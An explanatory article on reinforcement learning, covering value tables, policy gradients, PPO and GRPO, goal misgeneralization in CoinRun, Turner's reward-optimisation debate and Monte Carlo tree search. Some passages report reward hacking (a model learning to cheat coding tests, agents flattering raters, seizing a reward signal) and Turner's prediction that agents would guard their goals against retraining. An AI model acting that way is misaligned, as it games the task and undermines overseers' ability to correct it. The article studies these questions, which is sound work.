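# Explicit reward optimisation and learned heuristics in AI agents

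## Reward, policies and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it tends to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to build programs that play games, to control robots and to shape the behaviour of large language models. An agent trained this way can score well for two different reasons. Training may have left it with habits that happened to earn reward, or it may work out, when it acts, which of several possible futures would score highest. Two such agents can behave identically for a long time and then behave differently when circumstances change. This distinction affects where to look for the danger that an AI system will pursue the wrong thing.

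### A maze with numbers

For example, a small wheeled robot might be placed in a maze of three rooms. It begins in the start room, which has a west door and an east door. Each leads to a room with a north door and a south door. Behind each of those four doors is a box where the trip ends. The north box off the west room holds cheese, and a sensor there gives a reward of 10. The north box off the east room holds a cracker and gives a reward of 6. Both south boxes are empty and give 0, as does moving between rooms.

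The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the room. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state, here a door. The *reward* is the number that the environment or the training process assigns after each action, and it is different from the task. The robot's builders want someone to have cheese, but the training process uses only the reward of 10. If a faulty sensor gave a reward of 10 for an empty box, training would produce the same route.

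A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. "West, then north" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every door. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that are set during training.

Comparing policies requires a total. The *discounted return* from time t adds up all the rewards still to come, and counts the later ones for less:

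G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the robot in the start room would have no reason to prefer either door, since both give an immediate reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the trip to the cheese has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the trip to the cracker has a return of 5.4.

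A *value function* gives the return to expect from each state. In symbols, v_π(s) is the average of G_t over trips that pass through state s under policy π. The value depends on the policy. A robot that tosses coins can expect 5 from the west room and 3 from the east room, which makes the start room worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. For a robot that always takes the best door, the start room is worth 9. Real agents seldom have the true values, so in practice the term usually means a learned estimate of them. It is often handier to attach values to doors instead of rooms:

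| Room | Door | Immediate reward | Value, if the robot chooses well afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | West | 0 | 9 |
| Start | East | 0 | 5.4 |
| West room | North (cheese) | 10 | 10 |
| West room | South (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| East room | North (cracker) | 6 | 6 |
| East room | South (empty) | 0 | 0 |

Each value equals the immediate reward plus, if there is a next room, γ times the best value in that room. An agent can use this relation in two ways.

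### With and without a model

A *model-free* agent fills in the last column by walking the maze. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, a primer for biologists, describe the usual procedure. After each action the agent compares the value it had stored with what it got, meaning the immediate reward plus the stored value of the place where it ended up. The difference is the prediction error, and the agent moves the stored value some fraction α of the way to close it:

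new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next room − old value)

After enough trips, the stored values settle at those in the table. The robot then only has to look up 9 and 5.4 in the start room and choose the larger. A simpler model-free agent stores no values, only which door to take in each room. Policy-gradient training can produce this kind of agent. It makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

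A *model-based* agent has a floor plan and a list of the reward in each box, either supplied by a programmer or learned by exploring. Before it moves, it traces each route through the plan and calculates returns of 9, 0, 5.4 and 0. It then takes the first door of the best route. Checking four routes takes little computation, but every further two-way choice doubles the number of routes, and twenty choices in a row give over a million. Programs for larger problems therefore use tree search, which explores only the more promising branches.

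### Training and acting are separate questions

How an agent was made and how it chooses an action are separate questions that people often confuse. An agent can use a model in training, in acting, in both or in neither. The robot that learned its table by walking uses none at any stage. A traditional chess program with hand-written rules for scoring positions compares continuations before every move and may never have had any training. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned to score positions by playing against itself, then used those scores to look a few moves ahead. In Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990, a model generates imaginary experience and a model-free learner trains on it. The resulting policy can act without consulting the model. Specialists call this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning.

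In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied how much each use of a model contributes to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches in it. They tested variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robot control. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

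A variant that looked only one step ahead in training, and did not search when acting, reached a median of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute what the network should learn raised the median to 68.5%, and using search only to choose the moves from which the network learned raised it to 66.7%. Using search for both, but not in the final test, gave 90.3%. Search during training therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the one-step variant and the full program. Small-board Go and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright, were exceptions where search during the test mattered a great deal.

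An agent can thus owe most of its skill to planning yet do no planning when it acts. This is hard to detect from its score on familiar tasks.

### Telling the agent that the cheese has moved

Psychologists faced this problem early because they could not inspect a rat's stored values directly. They addressed it with the *revaluation test*, in which the experimenter changes an outcome's value or location and checks whether the animal adjusts its behaviour before experiencing the change itself.

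In the maze, the builders move the cheese to the south box off the east room and tell the robot before its next trip. The model-based robot changes two entries in its list of boxes and recomputes. Going west now leads to nothing, while going east and then south gives a return of 9, so the robot goes straight to the south box.

The value-table robot cannot use the news directly. Its value of 9 for the west door is a total, with no record that it came from cheese in a particular box. Drummond and Niv explain that the agent cannot adjust the affected part of such a number because it never stored the breakdown. The robot has to walk to the empty box to update its values. With α = 0.5, the first trip lowers the value of the north door from 10 to 5 but leaves the west door at 9, because the shortfall has not yet reached the start room. The second trip lowers the west door to 6.75 and the third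 to 4.5, which is below the east door's 5.4. On the fourth trip the robot goes east and takes the cracker. Its stored value for the south door is still 0, so it will never find the cheese unless it sometimes tries doors at random.

The animal version usually changes the value of the food, not its location. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by giving the rats an injection that makes them ill after they eat it. When the rats get the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so they cannot learn during the test that the lever leads to food they no longer want. Rats with moderate training, such as four daily sessions, press much less than before, while rats with extensive training, perhaps fifteen sessions, keep pressing. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual. People show both. Someone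 who has just moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may still take the turning to the old address when deep in conversation with a friend.

The classic account of these results is *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). It proposes that the brain runs both algorithms in parallel and relies on whichever estimates an action's value with less uncertainty. Early in training that is the planner, because a single experience immediately affects its estimates everywhere, while stored values spread backwards from the reward only slowly. Later, stored values can become the more reliable of the two, because each further step of planning adds some error and reading a stored value adds almost none. Habit should therefore take over first for actions far from the reward.

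The evidence fits reasonably well. Daw and colleagues conceded that the data on distance from the reward were less persuasive than the rest, but Drummond and Niv describe rats that learned, while hungry, to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested full, the rats kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain. The same animal can evidently plan one action and perform the one just before it out of habit. Brain lesions also separate planning from habit. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps heavily trained rats sensitive to whether they still want the food, while damage to the prelimbic cortex makes moderately trained rats insensitive to this.

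Revaluation is a useful but not decisive test for machines. A Dyna-style robot with an hour between trips could correct its floor plan, retrain its table on imaginary walks, and then pass without any planning at the moment of choice. A neural network that receives the news as part of its input might also pass without planning. If the cheese moved often during training and a message always gave its new location, the network may have learned only which door goes with which message. A failure is easier to interpret, at least when the agent has clearly received the information, because it shows that whatever chose the door was not using that information.

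### Three senses of "optimise"

Saying that an agent "optimises reward" can be a claim about its history, its workings or its results. The agent may be *optimised by* reward, meaning that training adjusted it according to the rewards it received. It may be *optimising for* reward, meaning that it predicts the reward from each option and picks the one with the highest prediction. Or it may be *optimal for* reward, meaning that no other policy would earn more.

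A robot that learned an accurate floor plan and reward list in training, and now plans its route with them, has all three properties: reward shaped its behaviour, it chooses by predicted reward, and it earns a high return. Each can also hold without the other two. The robot that stores only doors had its route shaped by reward, but it doesn't compare routes by predicted reward, and on the day after the cheese moves it collects 0 where a return of 9 was available. A planner that a programmer wrote from scratch, with east and west swapped in its floor plan, chooses its route purely by predicted reward. It has had no training, and in the original maze it ends up at the cracker. A clockwork toy whose bent axle happens to make it veer west and then north earns the maximum every time in that maze, without being shaped by reward or calculating anything.

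A system trained by reward does not necessarily seek reward, and a system that seeks reward will not necessarily do whatever earns the most of it. These inferences are tempting because they sound natural, but each claim needs its own evidence.

The value-table robot is hard to classify because it compares two estimates of future reward before it takes a door, but never works out what lies behind the door. Whether that counts as optimising for reward depends partly on the definition, and researchers disagree about much larger systems that raise the same difficulty. Planning is not proof of reward optimisation either, because a planner can use any score. If the list of rewards were replaced with a list of distances from the nearest window, the same search would take the robot to the window.

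These distinctions matter when an agent does harm by pursuing a score, because the remedy depends on which part of the system is producing the behaviour. Suppose a thin partition separates the start room from the cheese in the original maze, and the robot can ram through it. The builders don't want this, but it brings the reward one step sooner and raises the return from 9 to 10. A robot with stored habits will ram the partition only if it did so in training, perhaps by accident, and the reward then strengthened the habit. Correcting the sensor afterwards changes nothing until the robot has had more training. A planner could find the shortcut without any practice, and correcting the score it plans with would stop it at once. In a mixed system like MuZero, search might find the shortcut during training, and the network might keep it after the engineers have switched the search off.

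## How policy-gradient training turns reward into behaviour

Policy-gradient training can produce the robot that stores only doors, and developers use methods from the same family on language models. The arithmetic is short and shows where the reward enters the process and where it is no longer used.

### The REINFORCE update

Suppose a robot faces two doors, left and right, and the trip ends behind either one. Its policy is a network that gives each door a score, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

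P(left) = exp(z_left) / (exp(z_left) + exp(z_right))

Training should raise the expected reward J, which is the reward r(a) for each action a, weighted by the probability π(a) that the policy takes it:

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

Changing the network's weights, θ, changes the probabilities but not what lies behind the doors. The gradient of J, meaning the direction of weight change that raises J fastest, is therefore

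∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The robot can't compute this sum, because it finds out the reward only for the door it opens. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself, so every trip supplies one sample of it. Subtracting a fixed number b from the reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0. The result is a rule for changing the weights after each trip:

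change in θ = α × (r − b) × ∇log π(a)

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named rules of this form REINFORCE and proved that their average update points in a direction that raises expected reward.

The last factor contains one number for each weight, and together these numbers give the direction in which to change the weights to make the action just taken more likely. They depend on the network and the action, not on the reward. The middle factor is a single number. The update makes the action more likely if the reward exceeds the baseline b and less likely if the reward is below it. The learning rate α scales the step.

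For example, both logits might start at 0, with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. The robot goes left twice and gets a reward of 1 each time. The gradient of log P(left) is 1 − P(left) for the left logit and −(1 − P(left)) for the right logit. P(left) starts at 0.5, so the first reward raises the left logit by 0.5 and lowers the right logit by 0.5.

| | Left logit | Right logit | Probability of left |
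|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the first reward | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| After the second reward | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 |

Suppose that the right door would have given a reward of 2. The robot never opened it, so the numbers in the table stay the same, and the chance of choosing the better door has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about averages. On the first trip the robot was equally likely to go right, which would have shifted the gap between the logits by 2 in favour of right, whereas going left shifted it by 1 in favour of left. A single run can still drift towards the worse door, and it samples the better one less often as it does. With a baseline of 1, the two trips to the left would not have changed the logits.

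On longer trips, the same reward multiplies the gradient of every action along the way. If a robot spins on the spot, then goes west and north to the cheese, it becomes more likely to do all three. Over many trips, the spin occurs on bad ones as well as good ones, so its updates tend to cancel out, but this averaging can't separate two things that always occur together.

### What PPO and GRPO add

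REINFORCE is wasteful, since it uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. Repeating the update on the same batch often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a method, PPO, that makes repeated updates workable. It tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent took it, and maximises the average of

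min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here A is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. It replaces r − b, and the expectation usually comes from a second network trained as a value function. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.60. If the advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.40. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when an update has moved the probability the wrong way, so training can still correct it.

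Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with clipping set to 0.2 had an average score of 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because training left the policy much worse than random on one task.

In a language model the policy is the model itself, and each action is a token, a word or piece of a word. The value network PPO needs is then typically about as large as the model, and it has to judge half-finished answers although the reward usually arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is its reward compared with the group:

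A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in a group of 64 is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 7.9 and theirs is about −0.13. If all 64 are correct, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

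This training, which used groups of 64 answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. DeepSeek later used GRPO in other models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method is still used, with variations. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a program awards 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the method to a model that uses tools to solve mathematics problems, and omits the penalty for drifting.

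In all these methods, the reward scales an update and is then discarded. The trained two-door robot consists of the numbers 0.77 and −0.77, which contain no record that a reward existed. PPO's value network does predict reward, but the policy network chooses the action, and GRPO has no value network. A policy may still come to represent reward, which the update rule allows but does not require. Some recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, receive their past rewards as input and adapt when the rewards change.

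### A policy that learned to go right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of what a policy can learn instead. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places.

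The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was what the designers intended, but in training "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same rewards, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A raw success rate can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent picked up the relocated coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right picked it up in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

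Langosco and colleagues also replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The value network gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the value network therefore learned different proxies for the coin, even though they shared most of their layers and trained on the same rewards.

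Similar behaviour appeared in other games. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

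More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training, and their agent then found coins anywhere. These agents learned what distinguished rewarded from unrewarded behaviour in the levels they saw, so small changes to those levels had a large effect on what they learned.

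The CoinRun agent's failure to pursue a reward signal is weak evidence about agents that know what reward is. Its network saw only the pixels on the screen and had no memory, so it had no obvious way to form the idea of a reward signal distinct from coins and walls.

### Turner's argument

In the much-debated essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that even very capable agents will probably not make reward their main goal. Turner defined a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without eating pizza over pizza without the reward. In the maze, such an agent would choose an empty box whose faulty sensor gives a reward of 10 over a box of cheese whose dead sensor gives none. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward or searching for it.

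The argument starts from the update rule, under which reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it. Someone who enjoys a slice of pizza may have got there through thoughts such as "the shop is nearby" and "the slice is near my mouth, so take a bite", and the reward makes those thoughts stronger. If "this will be rewarding" was among them, it grows stronger too, but reward doesn't automatically create that thought.

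Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward if the agent tries every action. Turner pointed out that, by this logic, a learning algorithm could force a person to cross the world for cocaine merely because the drug would be very rewarding. People don't try every action, and an AI that did would soon destroy itself. An agent that has never seized control of its reward signal has never been rewarded for doing so, and training has therefore not reinforced that behaviour.

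The definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a trained agent will be a reward maximiser. Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Turner compared this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who care more about food, sex and friends than about how many descendants they have.

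Turner went further and predicted that an agent would first come to care about things other than reward, then use its intelligence to protect those goals. A robot that wants rubbish in the bin has a reason not to press its own reward button if it understands that doing so would retrain it to press buttons. This prediction depends on which goals form first and how well the agent understands its training, and the update rule does not determine either.

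According to a note added in 2023, the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Programs built to maximise reward explicitly are a different case, and Turner accepted that AIXI, an idealised program of this kind, would take control of its reward signal.

Turner also corrected the first step in a November 2022 edit, withdrawing the general claim that reward in policy-gradient methods reinforces the computations that came before it. The gradient changes the weights in whatever way most readily makes the action more likely, which need not strengthen the computation that produced it. The edited version says instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

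*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) provides evidence on how much the reasons behind an action matter. The researchers prompted the language model GPT-4o-mini in a way that encouraged it to cheat on coding tests, kept only the answers that did not cheat, and trained models on those answers without the prompt. GPT-4o-mini nevertheless cheated more afterwards, although GPT-4.1, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less. About a third of the reasoning in the training data stated an intention to pass the tests, and Turner saw GPT-4o-mini's increase in cheating as support for the original picture. The support is limited because the models were trained to produce the written reasoning as well as the answers, so the result doesn't show that training strengthens hidden computations when the visible text stays the same.

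### The first replies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but expected gradient descent to favour reward-directed ones over time. An agent that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by doing what it expects to be rewarded than by doing the task, wherever the two differ. He doubted that limited exploration would prevent this unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an agent trained on human ratings. If it can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like, ordinary training has constant opportunities to reinforce that habit.

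This is a strong objection, and the original CoinRun experiment doesn't resolve it, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere in 2% of training levels, the policy shifted towards pursuing the coin. Similarly, if the score often differs from success at the intended task, training should shift a policy towards whatever predicts the score. The policy might learn to pursue reward in general, or it might learn a collection of narrower habits, such as flattering the rater.

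Wei Dai suggested that a curious agent that receives its reward as an input might ask itself whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent answers no, a small change to its weights that made it answer yes would raise its expected reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had led to the essay, replied that if the agent never explores that answer, there is no gradient towards it. Oliver Sourbut took a middle position, saying that an untried action can't be reinforced except as a side effect of learning something else, but that much of the point of a reinforcement learning algorithm is to explore enough.

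A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the exact gradient of expected reward includes strategies that the agent has never tried. Training estimates this gradient from samples, however, and a strategy appears in them only if the agent happens to carry it out. How often that happens depends on the scale of training. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and 64 answers to each, or 9.2 million answers in one pass. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would appear about nine times. Each time it succeeded where the other 63 answers failed, GRPO would give it an advantage of 7.9. Strategies that require a long series of unlikely steps would still be too improbable to appear.

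Developers also respond to agents that explore too little. Daniel Filan defended the textbook statement that an agent's job is to maximise reward, arguing that researchers would replace a training algorithm that didn't do that with one that did. Another commenter quoted Eric Drexler, who in 2019 had described reinforcement learning systems as competing algorithms, subject to variation and selection by developers. This second round of selection makes a finished system more likely to earn high reward where its developers test it. Like the first, it doesn't favour an agent that wants reward over one that wants something that always comes with reward.

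Filan suggested that a complicated environment would reward a general habit of exploration, or trying new things in case they are good. This habit could lead an agent to take actions that its earlier goals gave it no reason to take. Turner replied that a capable agent would learn to avoid experiments likely to change its values, much as people can be curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime.

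Much therefore depends on how likely reward-directed thinking is when training begins. Turner asked why an early agent would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls, which is a reasonable question when the network starts from random weights, as in CoinRun. A language model, however, has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, some of it about rewards and tests, and Turner later acknowledged that it could therefore have such thoughts from the start.

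## How Monte Carlo tree search maximises a score

Researchers have to infer whether a network trained by policy gradients compares possible futures internally. A program that searches before it acts is easier to understand, because its programmers wrote the comparison themselves and the code specifies which number it maximises. The best-known method of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind used in its programs for Go, chess and video games. The *tree* is a record of positions that could follow from the present one, which is the root. Each move that the search examines adds a branch. The program repeats a cycle called a *simulation* hundreds or thousands of times before each move.

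### One simulation, step by step

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the cycle for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely from games against itself. A simulation begins with *selection*. Starting at the root, the program takes the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

It does the same in the position that results, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

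In the formula, s is the current position. Q(s,a) is the average value of the earlier simulations that took move a from s, and is 0 if there were none. P(s,a) is the *prior*, the probability that a policy network gives the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

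Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which is largest for moves with a high prior from the network and few visits in the search. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slowly as the search visits other moves. With c = 1, an untried move with a prior of 0.2 has a bonus of 2 after 100 simulations of other moves, and a single visit roughly halves it. In a two-player game, the values change sign at the opponent's turns, so the search models the opponent as choosing moves that are good for the opponent.

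*Expansion* adds the new position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move. Every entry starts with no visits, an average of 0 and a prior from the network. In *evaluation*, the same network estimates the result of the game from that position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If the game is over, the rules determine the result instead.

In the *backup* step, the program retraces the path to the root, adding 1 to each move's visit count and including this value in the move's average. If a move had an average of 0.5 after four visits and the new value is −0.5, its average becomes 0.3.

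After the last simulation, the program chooses its move by visit count rather than average value, and in matches it plays the most-visited move. A single lucky simulation can give a move a high average, whereas a move with hundreds of visits has kept a high score over many simulations.

### A tree with two moves

Suppose a player must choose between moves A and B, and the network gives A a prior of 0.7 and B 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, every later position has only one legal move, so each new visit goes one position deeper. The network values the first two positions after A at +0.6. These values are badly wrong, because the third position ends the game in a loss, worth −1. The line after B is much longer, and the network values each position on it at +0.3. The constant c is 1.

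| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value returned | New average for A | Visits to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.6 | 0.60 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.30 | A | +0.6 | 0.60 | 2 and 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.42 | A | −1 | 0.07 | 3 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.52 | B | +0.3 | 0.07 | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.60 | B | +0.3 | 0.07 | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.52 | B | +0.3 | 0.07 | 3 and 3 |
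| 7 | 0.50 | 0.48 | A | −1 | −0.20 | 4 and 3 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.50 | B | +0.3 | −0.20 | 4 and 4 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.47 | B | +0.3 | −0.20 | 4 and 5 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.45 | B | +0.3 | −0.20 | 4 and 6 |

Before the first simulation, N(s) is 0, so both scores are 0 and the search chooses the move with the higher prior. In the second simulation, A scores 0.6 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.95, and B, which has no visits yet, scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30. The third simulation reaches a loss at the end of the game, which lowers A's average from 0.60 to 0.07, and the search switches to B. It returns to A in the seventh simulation because A's bonus has grown, and it reaches the loss again. If the positions after B keep their value of +0.3, B will have 93 of the first 100 visits.

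With only three simulations, the program would have played A and lost. If the loss lay deeper than the search could reach, the same would happen after any number of simulations, because every visit would return +0.6 and seem to confirm the network's mistake.

After ten simulations A's average is still −0.20, although its true value is −1, because the average includes the two mistaken estimates. Traditional chess programs use *minimax*, which gives a position the value of the best line for the player to move, assuming the opponent makes the best replies. Minimax would have passed the loss up to the root at once. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave a reason to prefer averages when a neural network evaluates positions. The network's errors tend to cancel out when averaged over a large part of the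 tree, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the root.

Their program, AlphaZero, lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The match doesn't show how much of this strength came from averaging, because the programs differed in almost everything else. Averaging helps only if some estimates are too high and others too low. In the small tree, both estimates were too high, and only a true result corrected them.

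### What four kinds of program maximise

Plain Monte Carlo tree search has no neural network. To evaluate a new position, it plays random moves to the end of the game and records who won. The "Monte Carlo" in the name comes from these random playouts. The standard version, UCT, has no prior either, and its bonus is √(2 ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. It averages true results, but from badly played games. A position that only one precise sequence of moves can win may therefore look hopeless until the search finds that sequence.

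AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, mixed playouts with a learned value. According to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the value of a new position was

(1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the estimate of a value network trained to predict the winner of games that AlphaGo's strongest policy network played against itself, and z is the result of one playout. If λ = 0.5, v = 0.4 and the playout ends in a loss (z = −1), the position scores −0.3. The version with this equal weighting won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only playouts.

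AlphaGo chose playout moves with a small, fast policy rather than uniformly at random. This policy took 2 microseconds per move and matched human experts' choices 24.2% of the time, while the full policy network took 3 milliseconds and matched 57.0%. For the prior, AlphaGo used a network that imitated human players, which worked better than a stronger network trained by policy gradients. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. A prior apparently only needs to give the search good candidates, without having to identify the best one.

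AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts, and AlphaZero extended the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's search uses the learned value for unfinished positions and the true result for finished ones. Because chess games are often drawn, the value is an expected result rather than a probability of winning, with a draw worth 0. In the opening, few if any simulations reach the end of a game, so AlphaZero's choice of move depends almost entirely on its own predictions.

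MuZero goes further and does without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions. One turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The last predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. A simulation that goes l steps deep returns to the root

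G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) r_l + γ^l v

where each r is a predicted reward, v is the learned value of the last hidden state and the discount rate γ was 0.997 in Atari games. If two steps bring predicted rewards of 1 and 0, the final value is 5 and γ is 0.9, then G is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. Atari scores can run into the thousands and would swamp the exploration bonus, so MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree.

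MuZero's search uses the network's predicted values instead of true results, even when a game has ended. The search can continue past the end of a game, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same value there. In the two-move tree, the loss after A would have corrected the search only if the network had already learned to predict a loss at that position.

| Program | Source of the next position | Value that a simulation adds to the average |
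|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | Rules of the game | Result of a random playout |
| AlphaGo | Rules of the game | Half learned value, half result of a fast playout |
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Learned value, or the true result if the game is over |
| MuZero | Learned model | Predicted rewards along the path plus a learned value |

All four programs direct their search towards moves with a high average, but only plain tree search computes that average entirely from results that the rules assigned.

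### What the convergence guarantee requires

With enough simulations, the search finds the best move. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that it converges to the optimal policy when there is one agent, and to the minimax value in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a guarantee that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári established for UCT in 2006. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos explained in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that the search returns to every part of the tree infinitely often because the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing. True results eventually outweigh early misjudgements, and the best moves dominate the averages.

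The guarantee holds only if the number of simulations is unlimited, the search uses the correct rules, and the values at the ends of the tree are true results. Any prior must also be nonzero for every move that matters. During training, AlphaGo Zero replaced a quarter of each prior at the root with random noise, so that the search might try any move. For MuZero, such a guarantee could cover only the best behaviour according to its learned model, which might be poor in the real game.

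No practical search comes near the limit. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives around 10^360. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for each move in training, but Go has about 62,500 possible two-move sequences. A real search therefore explores a tiny part of the tree, chosen mostly by the prior, and relies on the value network for nearly everything beyond it.

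Convergence can also be extremely slow, even on small problems. The formula behind UCT's bonus assumes that the results of a move are independent samples from a fixed distribution, but in a tree they are not, because the search keeps changing which moves it tries further down. Coquelin and Munos built an example where this makes convergence extremely slow. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects their proof and extends it to AlphaZero's selection rule.

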